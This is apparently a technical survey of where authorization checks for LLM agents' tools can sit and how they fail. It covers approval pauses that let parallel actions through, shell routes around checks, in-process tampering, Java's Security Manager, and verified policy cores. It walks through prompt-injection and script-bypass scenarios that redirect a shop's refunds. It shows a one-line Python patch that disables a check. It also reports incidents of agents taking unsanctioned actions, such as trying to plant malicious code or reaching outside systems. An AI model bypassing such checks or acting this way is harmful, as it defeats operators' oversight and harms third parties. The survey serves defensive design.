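A tool in an agent resembles a page or an action in a web application, and a missing check is just as easy to overlook in testing. Developers should therefore omit checks in agents for the same reasons they do in web applications. Agent developers also get less help, since Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in authorization in three major frameworks. Omissions are probably at least as frequent as in mature web applications, although no study gives a rate applicable to an agent's tools.

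A missing check could do more harm in an agent than in a web application. A web application can usually identify the user who sent a request, and its database may limit what that user can reach. But the shop's agent uses the shop's own payment key for every customer, so a refund tool without a check exposes the whole account. If a tool passes on the customer's own credentials instead, the service it calls may reject an improper request even if the tool's developer forgot to check.

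In action (a), an attacker also has to get the model to follow the planted note, whereas anyone who finds an unprotected web page can send it a request directly. The flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark followed the planted note in only a minority of trials, so a single attempt is less likely to succeed than a request to an unprotected page.

Better developer habits would help much less with action (b). These studies all count checks that a developer could have written in a known place, such as before a database update, and the script bypasses every such place in the shop's tools.

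## Whether every action reaches the check

Even a correct check can't stop an action that never reaches it. Supporters of framework checks and supporters of outer boundaries disagree mainly about how to make sure every action reaches the check. Every tool call goes through the dispatcher, but a check there can still miss actions because the dispatcher may start several calls at once, repeat a call or lose control of one it has cancelled. A shell command can also have the same effect as a call that the framework blocked. A boundary outside the agent avoids these problems only if its operator has blocked every route around it.

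### Approval pauses that stop only one action

Most agent frameworks let a person pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls actually stop actions. Khan argues that an operator reasonably expects four things: no consequential action happens between the pause and the decision, a rejected action never happens, resuming a run doesn't repeat an action, and nothing more happens after a cancellation or timeout.

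Khan tested six frameworks, writing very small workflows for each in which ordinary functions replaced the model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each action wrote a line to a log, which showed whether it happened before or after the pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. Khan decided before each test which outcome would count as a violation, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

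| Framework and version | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action finished after cancellation | Action finished after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
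| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before a tool runs | Not tested | Yes | No, but the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway |

All five implementations that can pause for approval before a tool runs let a parallel action through during the pause. Only four are independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no pause to test.

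Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds but not for emails, and the model proposes a refund and a confirmation email together. In LangGraph, the following happens:

1. The framework starts both calls in the same step.
2. The refund call reaches the approval request and stops.
3. The email call continues, and the customer receives a message that the refund is on its way.
4. The step ends, and only then does the application show the request to a manager.
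5. The manager rejects the refund, but the email has already gone out.

A faster manager wouldn't help, because the email goes out before anyone sees the request. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran every time.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval request and one to three actions. All 577 actions in the same step as the request ran during the pause. The 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did not, nor did the 331 actions on other branches that were due in a later step. An approval request in LangGraph therefore holds back actions in later steps but not those in the same step.

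The repeated actions occur because LangGraph restarts the interrupted part of a workflow from its beginning, so an email sent just before the approval request is sent again after the approval. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work. When an action continues after a cancellation, the tool is usually running on a separate thread, which the framework stops waiting for but doesn't stop. OpenAI's SDK addresses part of the timeout problem by refusing to set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

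Whether the parallel email is a fault is debatable. Its tool had no approval requirement, and a framework maker could argue that the pause was meant only for the refund. But LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which sounds like a pause of the whole workflow. Khan calls the results a mismatch between what the controls appear to do and what they actually do, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which results are bugs.

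The finding also covers only some framework checks. Parallel execution causes trouble when the operator relies on a pause in one call to hold back another. If the framework instead runs a policy check before every call and waits for the answer, as *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes, the email gets its own decision.

### How often models plan parallel actions

The parallel action matters only if a model proposes several calls at once. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which a consequential call came in the same turn as a harmless look-up. GPT-4o did this in 14 percent of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. These are averages, and the rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, while Claude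 combined them in 34 of 100 runs of the transfer task but never in the clean-up task.

The service that delivers the model also affects the result. Llama's rate was close to zero through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, and 8 percent through a different provider. Khan found that Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek made no parallel calls through OpenRouter even when the only tools available were harmless look-ups, so a low rate there is not evidence that a model is being careful. None of the tested models is a current flagship, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

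Khan also connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. The consequential action happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18 percent), including every run in which the model had combined the calls. The test confirms that the framework behaves the same way with a real model. It doesn't measure how often a refund goes out before its own approval, because Khan's workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. A shop that puts the request directly before the refund would have a workflow like the 363 cases in which the action waited.

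On more realistic tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 of these turns, the model proposed a call that would need approval, and none of the 71 also included a harmless look-up. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

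Tasks often require several changes, however. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two. When Khan chose five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o proposed both in the same turn in all 500 runs. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to propose changes one at a time, because whether it does so depends on the task and could change with the next model.

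Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Six were about repeated work, five were about several approvals pending at once, and two were about cancellation. No user reported that one action had gone through while they were deciding on another. Users might not notice when this happens, but the reports give no evidence that it is common.

### Whether the repair has to be outside the framework

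Khan argues that any repair must either give up some parallel work or add a component that decides on every action just before it takes effect. If branches run at the same time and an approval request stops only its own branch, the framework must either make all other actions in the step wait for the decision or send every action to such a component. Otherwise, it lets some of the other actions through without waiting.

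Khan acknowledges that this argument doesn't establish where the component should be. It could be part of the framework, as in Yu's Metis runtime, which resolves every pending approval in a group of calls before starting any of them. In the shop, the manager would decide on the refund before the email went out. But even if the manager rejected the refund, the email would still go out unless it also needed approval or the model withdrew it.

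Khan argues for a component outside the framework because a company may use several frameworks in several versions, and would otherwise have to wait for every maintainer to fix the problem and keep it fixed. Switching to a more robust system doesn't remove the need for this component. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed activity so that it can recover from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions, but it let a parallel action through while a workflow waited for approval, and its documentation doesn't suggest that it would block one.

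### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs as a separate process. The developer wraps each tool that has an effect in about 20 lines of code, which ask SoundGate for permission and carry out the action only if it answers "release". Each request names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, and states whether the action needs approval. For a refund, the key might combine the word "refund" with the order number. SoundGate then goes through these steps:

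1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with the same key in this run, it refuses this one as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

A tool that is still running after a cancellation can finish its calculations, but step 1 stops it before it has any effect. Step 2 stops a restarted workflow from sending the same email again. As with ScopeGate, a retry has to reuse the original key. But if the key is only the order number, SoundGate will refuse a legitimate second refund for another damaged parcel in the same order.

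When every action went through SoundGate, none of the violations Khan had measured in the six frameworks occurred. In the test with live models, no action happened during the pause in any of 1,200 runs. SoundGate also didn't disrupt normal work in 20 τ-bench conversations where it approved every change immediately. It released all 20 changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

For parallel actions, SoundGate improves on the frameworks less than these results suggest. It cannot detect whether the framework is waiting for approval, so it holds the confirmation email only if the shop has marked emails as needing approval. Otherwise, it releases the email at step 5. The shop could also require approval for emails within the framework. SoundGate's advantage is that it handles each held action separately, whereas the five public reports show that frameworks have had trouble with simultaneous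 approvals.

Khan verified SoundGate's decision rules more thoroughly than is usual for agent software. He used one tool to explore all 74.8 million states of a model with a few runs and actions, another to prove the same rules for any number of runs and actions, and a third to check how the real program behaves when two requests arrive at once. A comparison of the model with the real program over 12 million random operations found no difference. The work uncovered two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

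These proofs cover what SoundGate does with a request, not whether every tool sends one. If the shop forgets to wrap its refund tool, the tool issues refunds without a check, just as it would if the developer had left out an ordinary authorization check. SoundGate also has no rule about destinations, so in action (a) it would hold the attacker's refund only until a manager approved or rejected it. In action (b), the script never contacts SoundGate.

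Khan therefore combined SoundGate with network restrictions enforced by the operating system, so the tools could connect only to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then gets a network error the first time it runs, and the developer finds out that the wrapper is missing. The script in action (b) would get the same error. Effects that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need further restrictions.

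SoundGate only returns a decision, and the tool then carries out the action itself. A real refund tool that can connect only to SoundGate therefore can't send an approved refund to the payment provider. This problem doesn't arise in Khan's framework tests because they need no outside service. The shop would need a trusted process outside the restriction to send approved refunds, and the result would be much like a gateway that holds the payment key.

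### Different routes to the same outcome

Khan's tests follow individual actions through a framework. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead examined which outcomes an agent could bring about by any route. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file, and examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI.

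Chen and colleagues inspected source code and ran experiments to find, for each outcome, the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. The participants are the agent, the user and, in some configurations, a second model that reviews the agent's requests. The group for deleting a file has one member if the agent can delete it alone, and two if the user must approve the deletion on every route.

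The table leaves out the four Gemini configurations with a reviewing model. The last figure for Gemini's Plan mode follows from the scores Chen and colleagues report.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach, of 599 | Outcomes that need someone besides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or a reviewing model | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 |
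| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 382 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 7 |

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode for working out what to do before changing anything. In OpenCode, Plan mode removes the main agent's built-in tool for editing files, but the agent keeps its shell and can delegate work to other agents that have one. OpenCode doesn't sandbox the shell in either Plan mode or Build mode, its normal working mode. The agent can therefore bring about any outcome in Plan mode that it can in Build mode, without anyone's approval.

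Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell itself, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76. About 69 of the remaining 76 need only the built-in reading tools. The two modes share a name and have a similar purpose, but only Gemini's blocks most of the ways the agent could change something.

This illustrates the graph condition for complete mediation, that a check or restriction works only if no path to the effect avoids it. If the shop responded to action (a) by removing the refund tool but left the agent with a shell and the payment key, it would be making OpenCode's choice. An obvious drawback of Gemini's choice is that an agent in its Plan mode can't do most of the work people want from a coding agent.

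Approval requirements change a different number. Codex can reach almost the same outcomes with approval as with full access, 597 against 599, but 279 of the 597 require a second participant. The average group size is then

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47

With full access it is exactly 1. In Gemini CLI, the reviewing model is added to nearly every group without reducing the number of outcomes. Outside Plan mode, the exceptions are 11 outcomes that are complete before the review, so the check comes too late for them.

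Chen and colleagues also point out that a sandbox still limits a program after a request has been approved, which supports putting one around any agent with a shell.

The counts describe what a configuration makes possible, not what an agent is likely to do, and they give trivial and disastrous outcomes the same weight. The count of 76 for Gemini's Plan mode is a minimum, because any route the researchers missed would raise the number of outcomes within reach. The results apply to particular versions of products that change often. A reviewer also counts as a full participant even if it reviews carelessly, and people approve most of the requests they receive.

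### Finding uncovered paths in the code

Developers can look for missing checks before they release a program. The best-documented case is the Linux kernel's security hooks, which developers placed by hand. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) turned the search for missing checks into a type-checking problem, which a program can handle automatically.

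The researchers labeled every sensitive object in the kernel, such as a file or a network socket, "unchecked" until it passed through a security hook and "checked" afterward. Functions that use the object in a sensitive operation accept only checked objects. The analysis tool, CQUAL, follows each object from function to function and reports an error wherever an unchecked object could reach one of these functions. There were far too many objects and functions to label by hand, so the researchers adapted a compiler and wrote scripts to do it.

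On version 2.4.9 of the kernel, CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of the system. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only set up an object or count how many programs are using it, which needs no permission. After the researchers had identified these functions by hand, 126 errors remained. An attacker could exploit at least one of the real problems. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel checked the file and then looked it up again before locking it, and the two look-ups could produce different files. The kernel's developers fixed this in later releases.

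The same team had also tried checking the hooks while the kernel was running, as *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes. That method also found some misplaced hooks, but it can examine only the paths that the test programs use, and ordinary programs would rarely have triggered the file-locking error. Static analysis covers paths that nobody has thought to test, but it produces more false alarms. It still had gaps in this case, because the tool ignored global variables and could miss an object extracted from another object.

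An agent's developer could use the same idea on a smaller scale. The function that sends payments could accept only a "checked refund", a type of value that only the authorization function can create. A refund tool that skips authorization would then fail to compile or, in a language such as Python, fail type checking. This would catch the missing check behind action (a) in any code the shop writes itself, but not the script in action (b).

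SoundGate comes with a simpler tool, a linter that searches an application's code for calls that bypass the SoundGate wrapper. It checks only functions that developers have registered as having effects, and a developer who forgets that a tool has an effect will probably forget to register it. The linter also misses calls to functions chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. Khan presents it as protection against accidents and recommends network restrictions wherever the operating system supports them.

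### Boundaries with an opening

An outer boundary can also fail, and a single mistake may then expose everything behind it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a critical flaw in the web framework Next.js that let attackers bypass authorization checks performed in middleware. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had left supposedly offline test environments connected to the internet. It believed that working isolation would have prevented four incidents in which its models gained access to other organizations' systems.

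Neither case justifies going back to separate checks in every tool. One boundary is much easier to test than 50 tools, and one repair fixes it for all of them. But the operator still has to test it, because an open boundary looks the same as a closed one while the agent does only what it should. A second check behind the boundary, for example in the refund tool, would also limit the damage from a single mistake.

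*ZeroGate* (2026), which presents a gate for agent actions, describes what such a test should include. The gate has to cover retries, other credentials, direct calls to a provider's software library, programs started from a shell, and background workers. Running the gate in a record-only mode can reveal routes that someone forgot to connect, but it can't show that the gate would have prevented anything. The operator should therefore try to reach the protected service directly with the agent's real credentials, and also switch the gate off and confirm that no other worker can carry out the protected action.

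The shop could do both with its payment provider's test system. It would run a script like the one in action (b) from the agent's shell and confirm that the provider receives nothing or refuses the request. Then it would stop the gateway and confirm that refunds stop too. If a refund still goes through, some part of the application has a route or a key that the gateway doesn't control. The shop would have to repeat both tests whenever someone adds a tool, a credential or a network connection.

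## Whether the check can be protected and verified

Even when every action goes through a check, the check can fail if an attacker alters it or its code is wrong. Anderson's other two requirements, that the check be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, address these failures.

### Sharing a process

A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The operating system stops one process from writing to another's memory, but it doesn't separate the parts of a single process. If the agent framework, the tools and the authorization check all run in one Python process, any code in that process can change the check.

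Suppose the shop's refund tool calls a function named *check_refund* in a module named *refunds*. One line of Python anywhere in the process can replace that function with one that approves everything:

```
refunds.check_refund = lambda *args: True
```

The refund tool still calls the check before every payment, so the check meets the "always invoked" requirement, but it no longer blocks any payments. The same code could instead add the attacker's account to the list of approved accounts, read the payment key or call the payment library directly. Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has much the same weakness, because code can usually replace a function stored on a shared object.

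How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can get code to run. If the support agent can only look up orders, issue refunds and send email, the attacker's text reaches the process as data, so the line above would not run if it were put in an order number. A check in the same process may then be adequate, unless a tool has a flaw that could turn data into code, like the file-writing flaw in LlamaIndex.

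But an agent that writes and runs code may be able to alter the check. Some frameworks run the model's code in their own Python process, where the code can include that line. A shell command runs in a separate process, so it can't change the check's memory as easily. But if it runs under the same user account as the application, it may be able to edit the application's source code or policy file, with the change taking effect at the next restart. On some systems, it can also attach a debugger to the agent's process and change its memory immediately.

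### The stated limits of Microsoft's toolkit

According to Microsoft's *Architecture*, enforcement in version 4.0.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit stops at the Python interpreter, as it does in LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

The toolkit has a "kernel" and four privilege rings, terms that suggest stronger protection. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post by mosiddi (2026), compares an agent that exceeds its ring to an ordinary program trying to access kernel memory. The processor blocks such a program, whereas the toolkit's rings are software that may share a process with the agent. Microsoft's documentation describes the operating system comparison as an architectural pattern.

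For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container with the toolkit inside. The container protects the rest of the machine from the agent, but the toolkit still shares an interpreter with the agent's code. The blog post also describes a "sidecar" arrangement, which puts the policy engine in its own container next to the agent's. Code in the agent's container can't rewrite the engine, but it might still skip the engine and contact the payment provider directly, unless a network rule blocks it or it lacks the necessary key.

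Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* also states that the toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while evaluating a policy. But if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action no rule permits.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that match tools by name. If the shop has a rule for "process_refund" and a colleague registers the same function as "issue_credit", only strict mode or a broader rule would stop it. The toolkit also doesn't manage the credentials an agent holds, so the script in action (b) could still find the payment key.

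### Java's Security Manager

Java is a long-running example of hand-placed checks inside a shared runtime. Its Security Manager dates from Java's first version in the 1990s, when web browsers downloaded small programs called applets and ran them on users' computers. The maintainers of Java's standard library put checks in its sensitive functions, such as those that open files. Application developers didn't have to call these checks, but someone had to turn the Security Manager on and write a policy for it.

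In OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the open-source project that develops Java proposed to phase the Security Manager out. It gave several reasons:

- Java no longer supported applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.
- Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, but the library had grown to contain hundreds of permission checks, and every new feature had to work with them. Permissions could also combine in surprising ways, so that a series of safe operations had an unsafe overall effect.
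- Developers could not restrict just one kind of access. To limit file reading to one folder, they also had to list every other permission the application needed.
- The Security Manager examined the permissions of all the code that had led to an operation. An application therefore often needed the permissions of every library it used, and the easiest solution was to grant everything.
- The checks were often unacceptably slow, so Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line.

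OpenJDK considered dropping the policy files and keeping only the ability to intercept and veto operations, but rejected the idea because the checks would have to stay throughout the library.

Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in March 2025. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) describes the work needed to maintain it. More than 1,000 methods (functions in Java's library) had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to temporarily raise their own privileges. For example, a program without permission to read files could still get the local time, so the library had to use its own authority to read the time-zone file. About 4,000 tests covered the Security Manager, some of them for specific exploits that had let untrusted code escape. Removing the mechanism and its tests would delete over 50,000 lines of code.

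Mullan and Buckley write that only a "tiny number" of applications enabled the Security Manager and that most of those granted all permissions to their code. This is an impression, unlike the maintenance figures. As support, they note that Java 17 warned anyone who enabled the Security Manager about its planned removal, and hardly anyone discussed the warnings. Several projects, including the Tomcat web server, had also dropped support for it. Mullan and Buckley recommend sandboxing Java programs from outside with containers, hypervisors or operating system features.

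### The defenders' reply

A container applies the same limits to everything in a process. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objects that most Java programs include libraries written by strangers, and the Security Manager could give each library only the permissions it needed. Without it, a library runs with all the permissions of the process. To address two of OpenJDK's complaints, Firmstone offers a tool that records the permissions a program uses and writes them into a policy, and a faster replacement for the component that reads policies. Developers still have to review the recorded policy, because a library that secretly contacts a server during the recording gets permission to do so.

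Firmstone concedes that other parts of Java had broken the original sandbox, and defends the Security Manager mainly as a way to limit the damage from an attack. A later objection, Loïc's *New candidate JEP*, points out that programs with plugins, such as the search engine Elasticsearch, still relied on it. Pressler (2021) replied to the earlier objections for Oracle in *JEP411*, saying that very few people had objected and even fewer used the Security Manager for security.

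Later events partly support both sides. Most of the Java community seems to have managed without the Security Manager, but several search engines needed a substitute. Elastic built Entitlements to keep a similar level of protection in Elasticsearch 9.0, and OpenSearch 3.0 also replaced the Security Manager. According to a proposal for Apache Solr, OpenSearch's replacement inserts checks into Java bytecode, much as an inline reference monitor does. The proposal is to adapt it to restrict Solr plugins. The code janhoy submitted for Solr only issues warnings unless an administrator turns on enforcement, so the new check is also optional.

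The comparison with agents is limited because a shop with 50 tools has far fewer checks to maintain than a library with more than 1,000, and a rule about refund destinations is simpler than a policy for every library in a program. Mullan and Buckley say that most current threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. The note in action (a) is malicious data, but a per-call check on the destination account can stop its effect.

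The history is more discouraging for agents that run code. Java's type safety and private variables protect a check from other code in the process much better than ordinary Python does, yet the Security Manager needed constant maintenance, and its maintainers eventually recommended a boundary outside the process.

### Agenra's verified core

Testing a check can reveal mistakes but can't cover every possible call, whereas a proof can, within its assumptions. *Agenra* applies proof to agents, using a policy language and a compiled core that decides on each call. The core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about the code.

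Suppose the shop's Agenra policy permits one refund, and only to the account that the order look-up returns as the paying account. The attacker's refund in action (a) would go as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, Python code translates the policy and installs it in the Lean core, which runs as a separate process.
2. The agent looks up the order. The core stores the paying account in a "slot" that only this look-up can fill, and only from the designated field. The account number in the delivery notes has no effect on the slot.
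3. The model proposes a refund to the attacker's account, and Python sends the call to the core.
4. The core finds no permission that covers the call and denies it.
5. Python receives the denial and doesn't run the refund tool.

In step 4, the core tests the call against each permission. Let a permission consist of an action α, a set of resources *R*, a set of allowed argument names *K* and a condition χ on the argument values. Write *R*\* for the same set of resources with each slot replaced by its stored account. The permission covers a call with action α′, destination *r* and arguments *x* if

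α′ = α ∧ *r* ∈ *R*\* ∧ names(*x*) ⊆ *K* ∧ χ(*x*)

The attacker's refund has the right action and argument names, but its destination isn't in *R*\*. If the destination were correct, the core would deduct the refund from the quota before Python ran the tool, so a failed refund would still count against it.

The table lists the main results and what each still takes on trust.

| Part of the system | Proved in Lean | Still trusted |
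|---|---|---|
| Permissions and quotas | No permission exceeds its quota | The installed policy contains the rules the shop needs |
| Look-ups | A slot disabled by conflicting results can't come back into use during the task | The look-up returns the correct account |
| Origin of an argument | The core's test agrees with the formal definition of an argument's origin | Tools do only what their declarations state |
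| One-use approvals | The core uses up an approval before the call runs | The reviewer made the right decision |
| Changes to a policy | If the core certifies a change, every previously allowed workflow remains allowed | Calls run one at a time, and tools return the same results as before |
| Path from policy to tool | Nothing | Policy translation, transport of messages, the dispatch path, and Lean's compiler and runtime |

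The proofs about policy changes address the problem that widening a permission can block an action the old policy allowed. Suppose a policy has two permissions, first one refund to account B and then one refund to account A. The core uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either account, a refund to A uses it up. A refund to B then fails, while A can receive a second refund under the other permission. On 51 policy changes written by *Agenra*'s designers, the checks certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Because these changes were invented, the result doesn't show how often the checks would succeed on real ones.

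A proof also can't supply a rule that the policy is missing. In one test, the agent had to send the public part of a private report to a colleague. The first policy required the content to be public but didn't require it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls captured during attacks, the policy allowed five that sent other public content, while a simple guard written by hand blocked all five. The core had followed its policy correctly. The researchers added a rule about the content's origin, which blocked the five calls.

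In a separate set of fixed attacks, a model with no guard made 15 unauthorized sends in 20 runs. Both the verified core and the hand-written guard reduced this to zero. Proofs therefore help mostly in cases that nobody thought to test, and tests like these can't measure that benefit. The Lean core adds little delay. Workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds with it, up to twice as long as with an equivalent Python checker.

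### Cedar's models and random tests

The proofs for Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's agent gateway, relate to its running code in a different way. *Cedar* (2024) describes a Lean model of the language and proofs of important properties of its design. The engine that makes real decisions is a separate Rust program.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) calls the method verification-guided development. The developers first write a short, readable model of each component in Lean and prove properties of it. They then generate large numbers of random inputs, run the model and the Rust program on each one, and compare the results. Cedar's policy validator checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. The developers found and fixed four bugs while building the model and proving the validator sound.

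Random testing can miss a difference that appears only on a rare input, so the proofs about the model don't fully carry over to the Rust program. Khan's verification of SoundGate also relied partly on random comparisons between a model and the real program. *Agenra* avoids this gap for its core decision functions by running the same Lean functions that its proofs describe, but it then depends on Lean's compiler being correct. *How We Built Cedar* warns that a bug in that compiler could become a security flaw, because the compiler produces C code and C doesn't prevent memory errors.

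Both approaches are much stronger than ordinary testing, and ScopeGate's early failure showed that they matter even for small programs. But neither establishes that an application requests a decision. *How We Built Cedar* describes the engine as part of an application's trusted computing base, and the application has to send the engine a request before each sensitive operation.

### A correct decision and a mandatory one

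A proof about a decision procedure typically has this form:

For every call *c*: if the procedure allows *c*, then the policy permits *c*.

Complete mediation requires a different statement:

For every protected effect *e*: if *e* happens, then the procedure has already allowed a call that describes *e*.

The shop needs both statements to be true. Together they imply that the policy permits every protected effect, but neither implies the other. Cedar's theorems all remain true for an empty application that never calls Cedar. In action (b), the first statement can be true while the second is false, because the script pays the attacker without requesting a decision on the payment.

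*Agenra* assumes complete mediation in its theorem about approved calls. Python must invoke exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked. The agent may call the execution interface but may not change the policy. Python enforces this restriction with references to particular objects in memory, but these don't isolate arbitrary Python code. A script in the same process could therefore call the refund function directly without touching the Lean core.

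The assumption can also fail without an attack on the process. *Agenra* warns that a framework violates mediation if it logs the exception from a callback and runs the tool anyway. LangChain does this by default, so a shop that connected the verified core through a LangChain callback would still pay the attacker after the core rejected the payment.

Evidence for the second statement has to come from the rest of the system, for example from type-checking the shop's own code or trying to reach the payment provider without going through the gateway.

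### Trusted computing bases compared

The five places for the check differ in how much other software has to work correctly for the check to work. All five depend on the policy and on the order records, because a check that reads the wrong paying account will approve the wrong refund. The table lists what else each one depends on.

| Place for the check | Other parts that must work correctly | How a script from the model could tamper with the check |
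|---|---|---|
| The tool's own code | Every tool that could reach the payment provider, all libraries in the process, and the language runtime | By running in the same process or changing the application's files |
| The dispatcher | The dispatcher and its hook, all tools and libraries in the process, and the language runtime | In the same ways |
| Inserted checks | The rewriter or a certificate checker, the list of operations that need checks, and the language runtime | Through native code or another route that the rewriter doesn't cover |
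| The operating system | The kernel or hypervisor, the sandbox's settings and any proxy | By exploiting a flaw in these parts or changing settings left within its reach |
| A gateway | The gateway and its policy engine, the key store, the identity service, and the controls that keep other keys and routes from the agent | By exploiting a flaw in the gateway's network interface, or with a stolen administrator's credential |

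The first two rows look similar because a dispatcher check doesn't remove the tools from the trusted computing base. A reviewer no longer has to confirm that each tool contains a check, but a malicious library in the same process can still alter the hook or make the payment itself.

The rewriter that inserts the checks can be small, as Erlingsson and Schneider's x86 tool was, and a certificate checker could be smaller still. But the checks rely on a much larger language runtime to stop the program from changing their data.

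A kernel is hard to verify completely because it is large. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although one machine runs only some of them, and Anderson considered even the much smaller GCOS supervisor too large to analyse. In practice, people trust the kernel because many experts have examined and attacked it for decades, which is useful evidence but not the complete analysis Anderson wanted. A virtual machine monitor can expose a much smaller interface to the agent's programs than a kernel does.

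A gateway also runs on an operating system, so its trusted computing base isn't necessarily smaller than a sandbox's. Its main advantage is that it is less exposed to the script, which can try thousands of system calls against the kernel of the agent's machine but can reach the gateway only by sending network requests. The part of the gateway that decides whether to allow a refund can also be small enough to verify, as with Cedar.

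This advantage disappears if the gateway has to rely on what the agent's process reports. If the shop's application reports which customer is signed in, and the gateway can't confirm it independently, code that controls the application can report a different customer. The application and every library it loads are then part of the trusted computing base again.

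## Whether the check knows enough to decide

A check can run on every action, resist tampering and be backed by proofs, yet still approve the attacker's refund because it lacks the information needed to identify the refund as the attacker's. This risk is the best argument for putting checks near the application.

### One refund at four layers

Suppose a customer paid 89 dollars for order 5127 and the parcel never arrived. The table lists what a check could learn about the refund at four places in the shop's system. In the shell row, a script issues the refund, as in action (b).

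| Place | Information available | Enough to judge the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | The order, the customer, the account that paid, earlier refunds, and the proposed amount and destination | Yes |
| Dispatcher | A tool name and three typed values: order 5127, 89 dollars and an account number | Yes, if the shop supplies a rule that looks up the order |
| Shell tool | A line of text, such as `python3 job.py` | No |
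| Kernel | A process sending encrypted bytes to the payment provider's address | No |

A more sophisticated rule in the kernel would not help, because at that layer a proper refund and an improper one differ only in their encrypted bytes. A check at a lower layer needs more information to make better decisions, and KAIROS gets it by decrypting the traffic.

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates the problem. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

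No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox allowed general internet access, so it treated downloading a tool and deceiving a stranger the same way. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. The incident doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the providers' misuse filters and had misstated the task in some runs.

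### One rule for typed tools and for a shell

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, wrote the same security rule for typed file tools and for a general shell tool. In their example, a company lets its agent read a confidential inventory and upload status reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the inventory must never leave the company. The agent runs three commands:

1. Upload the status report.
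2. Copy the inventory over the status report.
3. Upload the status report again.

The two upload commands are identical, so a check that evaluates each command separately can't allow one and refuse the other. Sistla and colleagues therefore used Dogwood, the AWS language whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

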